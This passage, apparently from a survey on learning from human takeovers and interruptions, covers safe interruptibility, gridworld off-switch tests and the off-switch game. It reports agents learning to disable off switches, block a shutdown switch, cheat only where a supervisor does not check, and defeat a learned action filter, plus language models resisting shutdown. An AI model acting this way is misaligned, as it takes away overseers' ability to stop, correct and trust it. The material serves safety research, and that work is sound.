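*ROVE* also makes its value estimate deliberately optimistic. Suppose operators recover from the same position in 40 steps once and in 100 steps another time. An ordinary average would be −70. *ROVE* uses an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to errors on one side. With a weight of 0.9 on the better outcome and 0.1 on the worse one, the value is −46, closer to what a good recovery can achieve. The robot then favours actions that do better than this estimate.

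Over three rounds of data collection and training, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. A policy trained with HG-DAgger, which copied the operators' actions directly, often hesitated and did worse on both tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone. This is the clearest evidence that copying poor takeovers can make a policy worse.

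### Predicting when a correction is needed

A robot working alone would benefit from recognising when a person would have stepped in. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, train a classifier to do this from only eight to ten supervised trips per task. Its positive examples are the five recorded states just before each correction begins.

The classifier is trained on the states preceding a correction because the person has already changed the states during it. The researchers compared it with a classifier trained on states during corrections, using ten trips with no person involved. The classifier trained on the preceding states switched on in all ten, while the other never did. In one task, however, it caught only 17 of 36 corrections in recordings not used for training.

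When the classifier switches on, the robot adds an adjustment to the action of its original policy. The corrections show which combinations of joint movements are useful, and two or three such combinations accounted for at least 96% of what people did with seven joints. The robot then practises within those combinations and uses the task reward to find the right adjustment. The researchers compared this with copying the corrections directly, using the same classifier. Each number is out of 12 trials:

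| Task | Original policy | Copying the corrections | Learning from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Putting a marker in a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Copying the corrections was no better overall than leaving the policy alone. A correction fits the exact position the robot was in, and the copied adjustments were typically almost four times as large as the ones the robot found by practice. Only the timing and direction of people's corrections were useful, not the exact movements. However, the classifier learns one operator's habits, so a more patient operator would produce a different classifier.

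### Needing fewer takeovers

Keeping someone ready to take over at any moment becomes expensive with many robots. In *UniIntervene++*, a program makes most of the interventions. It chooses among leaving the learning policy in control, steering the robot back to the path of a successful demonstration, and running a pre-written routine. Each rescue carries a small penalty, and the program regularly leaves the policy to act alone so that help doesn't hide how good the policy has become. Over five real tasks, the human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL, and the success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67%.

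*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that share one policy. Human takeovers are used only at the start, when HG-DAgger learns a reasonable policy from them. After that, the robots copy their own successes. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and looks for similar moments in successful attempts. It then trains more heavily on what the successful robots did at those moments. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. People still marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

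### When the person only nudges the robot

In a full takeover, the recorded action is entirely the person's. Many systems also let people blend their control with the robot's, so that the robot carries out

a = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × person's action

where α is the strength of the person's nudge, a different quantity from the learning rate in earlier sections. At α = 0.3, 70% of the recorded action is the robot's own. Suppose the coffee arm is moving right, toward the laptop, at 10 cm per second, and the person wants it to move left at the same speed. The blended action is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the cup still moves right at 4 cm per second. An arm that copies this as the correct action learns to approach the laptop more slowly.

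The arm would eventually move left as fast as the person wanted. If it copies each recorded action perfectly and the person nudges it with the same strength every time, its speed goes from 10 to 4, then −0.2, then −3.1, with negative numbers meaning left. After three rounds of correction, it is moving left at only a third of the intended speed.

There are still good reasons to blend the person's actions with the robot's. When someone takes over a robot hand, their own hand is rarely in the same pose, so the robot's fingers may jump and drop what they are holding. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by passing on only how the person's hand has moved since they stepped in. This cut the jump by 99.8% and failed grasps by 87.5% compared with switching directly to the person's pose. The system allows both full takeovers and nudges, and stores the action the robot carried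 out as the label. Policies trained on these labels did 19% better on average than policies trained on the same amount of data from ordinary remote control. Blended labels can evidently be useful, perhaps because many nudges only adjust an action that was already nearly right. The comparison does not show whether labels that isolate the person's part would do better still.

The remedy is to record what the robot proposed as well as what it did. In the coffee example, the log would contain a proposal of 10 and an executed action of 4, so the person changed the action by −6. If the designer knows that α was 0.3, dividing −6 by 0.3 gives −20, and the person's intended action was 10 − 20 = −10. If α is unknown, the designer can still tell from the log which way the person wanted to go.

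The proposals are worth keeping during full takeovers too. While the person is in control, the system in Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, continues to generate proposed actions from the policy and displays them in a headset. It treats these proposals as rejected as long as the person keeps control. When they let go, it counts the proposal on display as accepted. The system pairs each rejected proposal with what the robot did next from the same position, and training makes the executed action more likely than the rejected one. The formula is the same as for the choice between stopping a robot and letting it continue, with the policy's training error in place of the score.

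The researchers isolated the effect of the pairs by training HG-DAgger on the same corrections without the rejected proposals. With 25 trials per task, the pairs raised success from 40% to 68% on folding a towel and from 28% to 52% on a cooking task. They made little or no difference on two other tasks. The method's success fell to between 0% and 20% when the training data also included corrections from people who had no preview and reacted to what they saw, while HG-DAgger improved with the same mixture.

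A robot that logs its proposed actions shouldn't necessarily use them as input when it learns corrections. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* explains that a network trained to predict the person's action minus the robot's proposal can cancel out the proposal if it receives it as input. The network then has to learn the person's entire action from a few takeovers. In a simulated test, giving the network the proposal reduced success from 95.0% to 40.0%, below the original policy's 57.5%.

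### Removing one person's corrections

Several people may correct the same robot, and one of them may later move out, withdraw consent or turn out to have taught it something harmful. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) study how to undo that person's influence. They use simulated robots and scripted users, so they can rerun the whole history without one user and compare the result with what each removal method produces. They measure the remaining difference in units of the variation between training runs, so a distance of 1 means the difference is no larger than that chance variation.

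For full takeovers, removing a user's data works if the operator has logged every training update. Repeating the other users' sessions in their original order gave a distance of 0.91 on a delivery task and 0.90 with a simulated arm. Deleting the user's data and retraining on everything else at once gave 1.30 on the delivery task. The results differ because the last sessions have the most influence on the deployed robot, and retraining in one batch loses this effect of training order.

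With nudges at a strength of 0.3, repeating the sessions in order gave distances of 1.50 and 1.69, and none of the methods the researchers tried worked. Suppose Ana teaches the coffee arm to pass to the right of the laptop, and Ben then nudges it left. Because 70% of each action recorded for Ben is the robot's own, the habit Ana taught it remains in Ben's data after the operator deletes hers.

Logging the proposals doesn't solve this. Adding Ben's logged contribution to whatever the robot would have done without Ana did worse than repeating the sessions, at every strength of nudge, because the size of Ben's nudge depended on what the robot was doing. If the arm was moving right at 10 and Ben wanted −10, he contributed −6. Without Ana, the arm might have been at 0, and he would have contributed only −3. Even when the researchers gave the software each user's true preferred action, the robot's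 actions stayed about as far from the goal. Ana had also changed which situations Ben saw, so the log couldn't include the corrections he would have made in situations he never saw.

An operator might instead stop accepting corrections from the harmful user and let the others retrain the robot. In one test, a user had taught the robot to prefer one of two gaps in a wall, which raised its use of that gap by 66 percentage points. After eight more rounds in which everyone else preferred the other gap, 10 points of that increase remained, because the old corrections were still in the training data. Deleting them reduced the increase to 1 point.

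The log is less useful for finding out who taught the robot what. When one of three users was clearly harmful, the log could be used to identify that user in 85% to 95% of runs. But with six users who had ordinary differences in taste, ranking their influence from the log was no better than counting how often each had corrected the robot.

Real people are less consistent than these scripted users, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. A builder who may later have to remove a person's corrections from the policy should still prefer full takeovers to nudges, and record the order and random seeds of all training updates. The log and every copy of the policy saved after the person's first session also contain their corrections, so the operator must delete these too after retraining.

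## Keeping interruptions from distorting what is learned

A robot that learns from reward can learn from being stopped even if its designer never intended it to. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so a carried box earns a reward of 1 and a sorted box earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone shuts it down and brings it indoors, so it earns nothing. Carrying is then worth 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go outside, so the robot learns to stay in and sort.

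The owner still wants the boxes carried in. The shutdowns only protected the robot from the rain, but in its data they look like a consequence of going outside.

### An interruption as a temporary policy

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a policy that someone temporarily imposes on the agent. The agent's own policy picks its actions until a person presses the button, and then an interruption policy, such as holding still or returning indoors, takes over until the interruption ends. The world works as before, and only the source of the actions changes. This framing helps because some learning algorithms can learn about one policy while following another.

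The designer also sets an *interruption ceiling*, p_t, the upper limit on the probability that an interruption takes effect at time t. If the ceiling is 0.9, one press in ten does nothing. The ceiling is part of the agent's software and does not depend on how often people press the button.

The off switch must sometimes fail so that the agent can learn. If someone stopped the coffee arm every time it came near the kitchen door, the arm would never learn what the route past the door was like. The ceiling on the probability that the off switch works therefore starts below 1 and rises toward it, so in the long run the switch almost always works.

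The probability that the button works has to rise slowly. Suppose a person presses the button every time the arm reaches a certain position. On the nth visit, the arm tries a random action with probability 1/√n, and the button fails with probability 1/√n. The chance that the arm tries a random action without being interrupted is then 1/n. The sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit, so the arm keeps experimenting forever. If the button failed with probability 1/n instead, the chance would be 1/n^1.5. These chances add up to about 2.6, so the arm would complete fewer than three experiments there on average, however long it ran.

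With the slower schedule, one press in ten still fails on the hundredth visit and one in a hundred on the ten-thousandth. That is unacceptable for a switch that protects a child, so a builder would have to do this part of the training in simulation or not let the agent learn in dangerous places. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that these schedules are designed for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. If the operator interrupts less often, the ceiling on how often a press works can rise faster.

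An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any pattern of interruptions and any interruption policy, some ceiling on the probability of interruption can rise to 1 over time while the agent's own policy becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. The test compares the two policies from the situations the agent actually reaches, including those where an interruption has left it. A safely interruptible warehouse robot would keep going outside for boxes, however often people shut it down in the rain.

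### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example. In state 1, action *a* earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action *b* earns 0.9 and stays in state 1. In state 2, action *a* also earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take *b*, which earns 0. The discount is 0.5, so each reward counts half as much as the one before. For the coffee arm, state 2 could be the stretch past the kitchen door, and *b* in state 1 could be a detour that avoids it.

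If nobody interrupts, always choosing *a* is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If a person interrupts half the time in state 2, the same policy is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, counting only one interruption. Always choosing *b* in state 1 is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an agent that counts interruptions as part of the task prefers *b*. It then never enters state 2 and is never interrupted, but it keeps choosing *b* even though *a* is worth more without interruptions.

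Whether an agent counts interruptions depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that store an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for each action *a* in each state *s*. After each step, both move the estimate part of the way toward a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α × target

Here α is the learning rate. With reward *r*, discount γ and next state *s′*, the targets are:

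- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent takes next

Q-learning is called *off-policy* because its target assumes the best next action, whatever the agent does, while Sarsa is *on-policy* because its target depends on the agent's actual behaviour.

Suppose both algorithms already have the correct estimates for a world without interruptions. Both states are then worth 2, and *b* in state 2 is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent takes *a* in state 1, earns 1 and arrives in state 2, where a person interrupts and forces *b*. Q-learning's target for the step from state 1 is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so its estimate doesn't change. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate falls from 2 to 1.95. The estimate for the detour is 1.9, so three interruptions in a row make the detour look better.

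Q-learning still uses what happened during the interruption. It records that *b* in state 2 earns 0, which is true, but this doesn't lower its estimate of *a*.

Sarsa needs only a small change. When someone interrupts, the software also works out which action the agent's own policy would have chosen and uses that action in the target. In the example, that action is *a*, so the target is 2 again. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe Sarsa.

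### What the guarantee requires

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible, and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Their proof depends on several conditions that would be hard to meet with a real coffee arm.

The world must have a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. A robot arm that has poured coffee into a laptop, for example, can't get back to a state in which the laptop works. The agent must also be able to start again after an interruption, since an agent that stays off forever learns nothing more.

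The agent must try every action in every state endlessly. Real training covers only some situations and may leave the agent's behaviour in the others undetermined. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a related argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to end up with any of the reward functions that would have produced the best behaviour in training. If training never visited the states around shutdown, many of those functions reward avoiding shutdown, and Krakovna and Kramar construct cases in which most do. Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of equal likelihood, but even without that assumption, training may leave behaviour in unvisited states undetermined.

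The reward function must also be correct, because a safely interruptible agent with a wrong one will faithfully learn the wrong task.

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee only removes the interruptions' effect on learning. A safely interruptible arm will still take the shortest path to the table if that path happens to put its elbow in front of the switch.

Orseau and Armstrong also show that an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable world can be safely interruptible in a weaker sense, on average over time. Nobody can build this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable reward-seeking agent must resist being stopped. They leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as an hour of maintenance every night at 2 a.m. An arm should not ignore those, because it should prepare by putting the cup down first.

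### Tests in small simulated worlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested these predictions with neural networks instead of tables of estimates. Their off-switch world is a small grid in which an agent walks down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One square in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends. The agent can take a longer path to first step on a button that disables this interruption.

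"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two agents, each trained for a million steps. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button that disables interruptions, although this changed its average score by only about 4 points. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions.

Leike and colleagues made two changes for Rainbow. During an interruption, the agent might propose moving left while the mechanism moves it up into a wall. They had to change their software so that Rainbow learned from the move up, because learning from its proposal would have taught it that moving left gets an agent stuck. They also turned off a common speed-up that adds several steps of actual reward to each target, because it makes Q-learning partly on-policy. A standard version of Q-learning may therefore not behave as the theorem guarantees.

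Another world in AI Safety Gridworlds shows the drawback of ignoring changes to an agent's actions. The agent can collect 5 points by drinking whisky on its way to the goal, but afterwards it moves at random 90% of the time. Rainbow learned to drink the whisky because it estimated future rewards as if it would walk straight to the goal afterwards. It learned to avoid the whisky when it used Sarsa's update rule instead.

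*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that an agent's response to interruptions depends on the quantity its algorithm ends up maximising. The results above suggested that off-policy agents ignore interruptions and on-policy agents respond to them, but Safe Sarsa is on-policy and ignores them. The paper compares four algorithms, including an evolution strategy, which tries many variations of a policy and keeps those that earn the most in total.

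In one test, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Completing the task as intended earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Whenever the agent is about to do the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

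| Algorithm | Behaviour in the supervised task | Average reward there | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses the real task, exploits everywhere, gets caught | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa | Same as Q-learning | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and exploits it | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Chooses the real task, exploits only in reality | 2.7 | Yes | No |

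The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% rule. An honest agent would average 1.8. The evolution strategy beat that average by behaving well where the supervisor checked and cheating where it mattered. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Safe Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because these algorithms make the flaw in the reward obvious.

No algorithm handled both the off switch and the whisky correctly. Langlois and Everitt explain that a designer can do so by choosing which action the software records. If it records the action the agent carried out, Q-learning ignores any change made to the action the agent proposed. If it records the proposed action, Q-learning treats the change as part of the world and adapts to it. The coffee arm should therefore learn from executed actions when a person stops it and from proposed actions when a worn joint makes it miss.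 This is another reason to log both, as the last section recommended for takeovers.

### Several agents learning together

An agent can also learn from interruptions of other agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam rides in the front car and sometimes takes control to brake, which slows both cars. Bob rides in the car behind and never intervenes. Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is very close, so Bob's car learns to follow closely, even though it loses some reward for doing so. Adam's controls still work, but he is now afraid to use them if there is snow on the road.

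Giving each car an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own doesn't solve this. The best policy for one car depends on what the other does, so there may be no fixed best policy. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore use a different standard, called dynamic safe interruptibility. It requires that the agents still explore endlessly, and that what they learn from a given situation and set of actions not depend on how likely interruptions are.

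Q-learners meet this standard if each one sees everyone's actions and estimates the value of every combination. This quickly becomes impractical, because ten agents with four actions each have more than a million combinations. Agents that track only their own actions don't meet the standard. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 point if they match. The second agent currently chooses 1, except on the 10% of steps when it picks at random, and interruptions force it to choose 1. When the first agent chooses 0, it earns the point 5% of the time if nobody interrupts the second agent, but 2.5% of the time if interruptions take effect on half of all steps. The first agent's estimate of the value of choosing 0 therefore depends on how often people interrupt the second agent.

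El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by sending every agent a signal whenever someone interrupts any of them and deleting those steps from the training data. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted data causes bias, but it works here because the interruption depends only on the situation and the chosen actions, not on what happens next.

A person watching a robot arm carry coffee over a laptop stops it when the cup starts to wobble. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data would therefore leave only those on which the cup stayed steady, and the arm would learn that carrying coffee over the laptop always goes well.

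### Agents trained by policy gradients

Most reinforcement learning of current language models uses policy-gradient methods, which include A2C. These methods run the policy, compare the reward that followed each action with the expected reward, and make actions that did better than expected more probable. Interrupted attempts earn less total reward, so these methods make whatever led to the interruption less probable. Langlois and Everitt didn't test such a method, but A2C's behaviour in the off-switch world is what their theory predicts for an agent that maximises total reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

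Choosing which action to record is also harder for policy-gradient methods. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed systems in which software replaces an agent's unsafe actions. They note that learning from the executed action suits off-policy methods, while on-policy methods need data about actions that their own policy chose. But if a policy-gradient agent learns from its proposed action instead, that action gets credit or blame for the results of the override.

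*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) avoids this distortion by leaving overridden steps out of the policy update. Its simulated drones learned to fly to a destination through other traffic using PPO, a common policy-gradient method. A second network, the critic, predicts future reward and still learns from every step. The share of training flights with an override rose gradually from 0 to 50%, so the drones first learned to fly without interruptions.

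This solves only part of the problem. The critic learns to predict reward with interruptions included, and the actions before an override still get credit or blame for what follows. If a certain route often led to an override that reduced its reward, the drone could still learn to avoid that route. The experiment wasn't designed to detect this, because the training overrides came at random times regardless of what the drone did.

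Conrad and colleagues focused more on what happens when the drone regains control. Its network keeps a memory of the flight, and during an override that memory records the results of someone else's steering. In 15% of test pairs, a drone with an ordinary memory collided after an override but not in an identical flight without the override. Wiping the memory made this worse. Giving the network two facts, that an override had happened and what the network had proposed on the previous step, reduced the rate to between 4% and 6%. An agent may therefore need information about an interruption to act well afterwards, even if it should not learn to avoid interruptions.

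A policy-gradient version of Safe Sarsa might end the recorded attempt at the interruption and add the critic's estimate of what would have followed. In the two-state example, a critic trained only on uninterrupted attempts would value state 2 at 2, so *a* in state 1 would still be worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The critic would need enough uninterrupted attempts to learn this, so a ceiling would again be necessary. None of these studies tests the idea.

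Riedl and Harrison propose a similar method that doesn't rely on a critic. When someone presses the button, the software switches the robot's sensors and motor commands to a simulation, where it continues its task and keeps earning reward while the person moves the real robot to safety. They also explain why simpler fixes fall short. If the software pauses learning during a stop, the robot still earns less on that trip. If the designer hides the button from the robot's sensors, the robot can still discover that locking a door leads to longer trips. Extra reward can make up for the loss, but only if the software adds the right amount in the right states. "When uncertainty is not enough to make the agent defer" discusses a more exact form of compensation.

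In a grid world, a trained agent earned 9,967 points per trial when nobody used the button and 5,655 when someone did, so an agent that was still learning would have had a strong incentive to disable the button. But the simulation has to be very accurate, because the robot may learn to avoid the button if the task is harder in simulation, or to press it if the task is easier there.

For language models, the evidence that training affects how they respond to shutdown is indirect. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. When agents in the *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests didn't comply with a shutdown request, one reason they gave was that they were putting the task first. Training that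 rewarded only finished tasks might well produce this behaviour, but an agent's explanation doesn't show what caused it. The section "Testing that a trained agent can be stopped" covers such tests.

### When a stop shows that the reward is wrong

Ignoring stops during learning is right if the reward is correct and people stop the agent for unrelated reasons. But someone may stop the coffee arm because its reward doesn't account for the laptop. If the arm learns nothing from these stops, it will keep trying to cross the laptop, and the person will have to stop it on every trip.

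The obvious way to learn from stops is to deduct reward for each one, as RLIF does for takeovers. The trouble is that the arm can avoid this penalty either by behaving better or by making itself harder to stop. Suppose a delivery earns 1 point, going around the laptop costs 0.1 in extra movement, and blocking the switch costs 0.2. The person stops 80% of the trips that cross the laptop. They also stop 5% of the trips that go around it, because of a child in the kitchen. The table shows the average reward for each behaviour, with the best in bold:

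| Behaviour | Chance of a stop | Arm ignores stops | Stopped trips earn no delivery point | Stops also cost 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the laptop | 80% | **1.00** | 0.20 | −1.40 |
| Go around it | 5% | 0.90 | **0.85** | 0.75 |
| Block the switch and cross | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** |

If a robot arm's learning ignores stops, the arm never blocks the switch, but it also never learns to avoid the laptop. When the only consequence of a stop is a lost delivery, the arm happens to learn the right behaviour. Adding a penalty for being stopped makes things worse, because some stops have nothing to do with the arm's behaviour. Blocking the switch prevents those stops and going around the laptop doesn't, so a larger penalty increases the advantage of blocking.

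Penalizing an agent for being stopped is safer when the agent can't influence whatever stops it. Krasowski and colleagues tested systems that check each action of a simulated pendulum or drone against a mathematical model. Penalizing the agents each time the check intervened improved training, and the agents had no way to tamper with the check. A check that is itself a learned model may be easier to fool. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

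### Learning from a stop without rewarding avoidance

One approach is to put the switch out of the agent's reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms that run outside an AI agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. A builder could wire the coffee arm's switch straight to its power supply and mount the switch where the arm can't reach it. This makes a penalty much less risky, but it doesn't protect the person's willingness to press the switch, which can weaken without any tampering, as in the example where Bob's car never touched Adam's brakes.

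Another approach is to keep the agent close to a policy that people already trust, as RIFT does in "What a switch-off tells the agent". If the earlier policy never blocked the switch, the agent would lose reward by starting to block it. This penalty also discourages good new behaviour, and it doesn't help if the earlier policy already blocked the switch.

An arm that only copies takeovers also avoids the problem, but a plain stop gives it no action to copy.

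The most promising option is probably for the software to treat a stop as evidence about the objective and change the weights, as described in "What a switch-off tells the agent". It would then train the policy on the new objective with an algorithm that ignores interruptions. Suppose a few stops lead the software to put a penalty of 1 on crossing the laptop. Crossing is then worth 0 and going around is worth 0.9. Blocking the switch lowers either value by 0.2, so the arm learns to go around the laptop and gains nothing from preventing stops.

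These studies tested the two halves separately, and combining them would create some new problems. If the arm accidentally blocks the switch, the software could treat the uninterrupted trip that follows as approval, unless it checks that the person could have reached the switch. The software could also misinterpret a stop, and the policy would then learn that mistake thoroughly.

The builder also has to decide which stops count as evidence. A sensible default is to keep every stop out of the reward total and to change the objective only when the person confirms that the arm was doing something wrong. If the software wrongly ignores a stop, someone has to press the switch again on a later trip, but if it wrongly learns from one, the arm may avoid a task that people still want done, as the warehouse robot did.

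This arrangement works for an agent that learns by trial and error from past trips. But an agent that can plan ahead might predict that a stop will change its objective, and prevent the stop because the change would score badly under its current objective.

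## Giving the agent a reason to leave its off switch working

An agent that can plan ahead can work out that blocking its off switch leads to more deliveries, without first blocking it by accident. Suppose the coffee arm earns 1 point per delivery and its model of the kitchen predicts that the person will stop one trip in five. If the arm leaves the switch alone, it can expect an average of 0.8 points per trip. If it blocks the switch and loses 0.05 points for the extra movement, it can expect 0.95. An arm that plans for the most points will therefore block the switch before anyone has ever stopped it.

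Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a small mathematical model, the off-switch game, to find out what kind of objective would make it better for an agent to leave its off switch alone than to disable it.

### Why a fixed goal is a reason to avoid being stopped

In a 1951 radio talk that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote, Alan Turing imagined people controlling intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he left open whether this would work.

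*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives the main reason an agent might not leave its off switch working. A robot whose only goal is to play good chess can't play once someone turns it off, so preventing shutdown serves its goal. So does getting more computing power or copying itself. Stuart Russell, who helped create the off-switch game, gave the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016). This robot has a strong incentive to disable its off switch because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

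The argument that a machine will resist being switched off doesn't depend on a survival instinct. Many people have objected that only living things try to survive, and that a machine will not resist unless someone programs it to protect itself. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls audience members standing up and shouting such objections. But the coffee arm's score counts only deliveries, and blocking the switch is still its best plan. The argument does require that the agent takes the switch into account when planning and that more running time helps it achieve its goal. Omohundro grants that the argument fails for odd goals, such as turning oneself off.

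Researchers disagree about how general the incentive is. Clark (2026) reviews the evidence in *The Veto Variable*. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it best to keep many options open, and a shutdown usually closes them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that an agent with randomly chosen desires has at most a 50% chance of choosing to promote its own survival. Clark replies that an early shutdown sets back goals that take time to achieve, however common such goals are, but concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size. The agent must also have a way to prevent the shutdown, and using it must gain the agent more than it loses. If the coffee arm lost 0.25 points by blocking the switch instead of 0.05, leaving the switch alone would be the better plan.

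The worry now has some experimental support. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites tests in which language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot is considering one action, such as carrying the coffee along its planned path. The action is worth U to the person, where U can be positive or negative, and doing nothing is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value of U.

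The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, leaving the person no chance to stop it. It can switch itself off. Or it can wait, letting the person see what it is about to do and leaving the switch working. If it waits, the person either presses the switch or lets the action go ahead.

| Robot's choice | Person would press the switch | Person would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
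| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive these payoffs, because the robot's objective is to get the person the best outcome. The robot therefore does better when a harmful action is stopped. This is the most important difference from the arm that earns a point per delivery, which gets its point whether or not the person wanted coffee carried over a laptop, and so can only lose points by being stopped.

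The game is deliberately simple. It treats blocking the switch, outrunning the person and acting without telling them as the same choice, and the agent incurs no penalty for any of them.

### Why waiting is never worse

Suppose the person is rational, in the sense that they press the switch exactly when U is negative. If U is 6, they let the robot act and the outcome is worth 6. If U is −6, they stop it and the outcome is worth 0. Waiting therefore always yields the larger of U and 0. Acting at once yields U and switching off yields 0, and neither can be more than the larger of the two. Since this holds for every value of U, it also holds on average, whatever probabilities the robot assigns:

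E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the two alternatives.

Waiting is strictly better if U might be positive and might be negative. Compared with acting at once, the robot avoids the bad outcomes. Compared with switching off, it gains the good ones. The incentive to wait, written Δ, is the smaller of these two advantages:

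Δ = min{ Pr(U > 0) × average gain when U > 0, Pr(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0 }

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example of Russell's. A software assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as it can tell, the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant proposes the hotel and waits, Alice accepts with a probability of 60%, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Waiting gains 8 because it avoids the 40% of cases in which the booking would be worth −20 on average.

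A confident assistant also gains by waiting, but much less. If the booking is worth between −10 and 90, the assistant is 90% sure that Alice will like it. Booking at once is worth 40, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Waiting doesn't help an assistant that is completely sure, but it does no harm if Alice is rational.

### Why a veto is more than information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average, because they can always ignore it. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value and will certainly update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the person's choice whether U is positive or negative, which is what it needs to know.

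Neth points out, however, that someone who receives information can still choose any option, while a robot that waits gives up that choice. If Alice rejects the hotel, the assistant can't go ahead and book it.

This makes no difference while Alice's answers are always right. But suppose 2% of them are wrong, perhaps because the assistant sometimes mishears. For the confident assistant, waiting is now worth 0.9 × 0.98 × 45 − 0.1 × 0.02 × 5, or about 39.7, which is less than the 40 from booking at once. Hearing the answer and then deciding would still be worth 40, because the assistant would book regardless of what Alice said. An agent can therefore have a reason to listen to people without a reason to let them stop it. In this example, booking at once becomes better than waiting when more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers are wrong.

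Good's assumptions may also fail. Neth notes that an agent designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes may sometimes do better by its own standard if it refuses free information. The same may be true of an agent that allows for errors in its own updating. Allowing for such errors is reasonable because exact updating often takes too long to compute.

### How much human error the agent can tolerate

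A simpler version of the game shows how human mistakes affect the decision. The action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly reduces the game to two yes-or-no uncertainties, one about the action and one about the person.

Suppose p is at least 0.5, so that acting is at least as good as switching off. The values are then:

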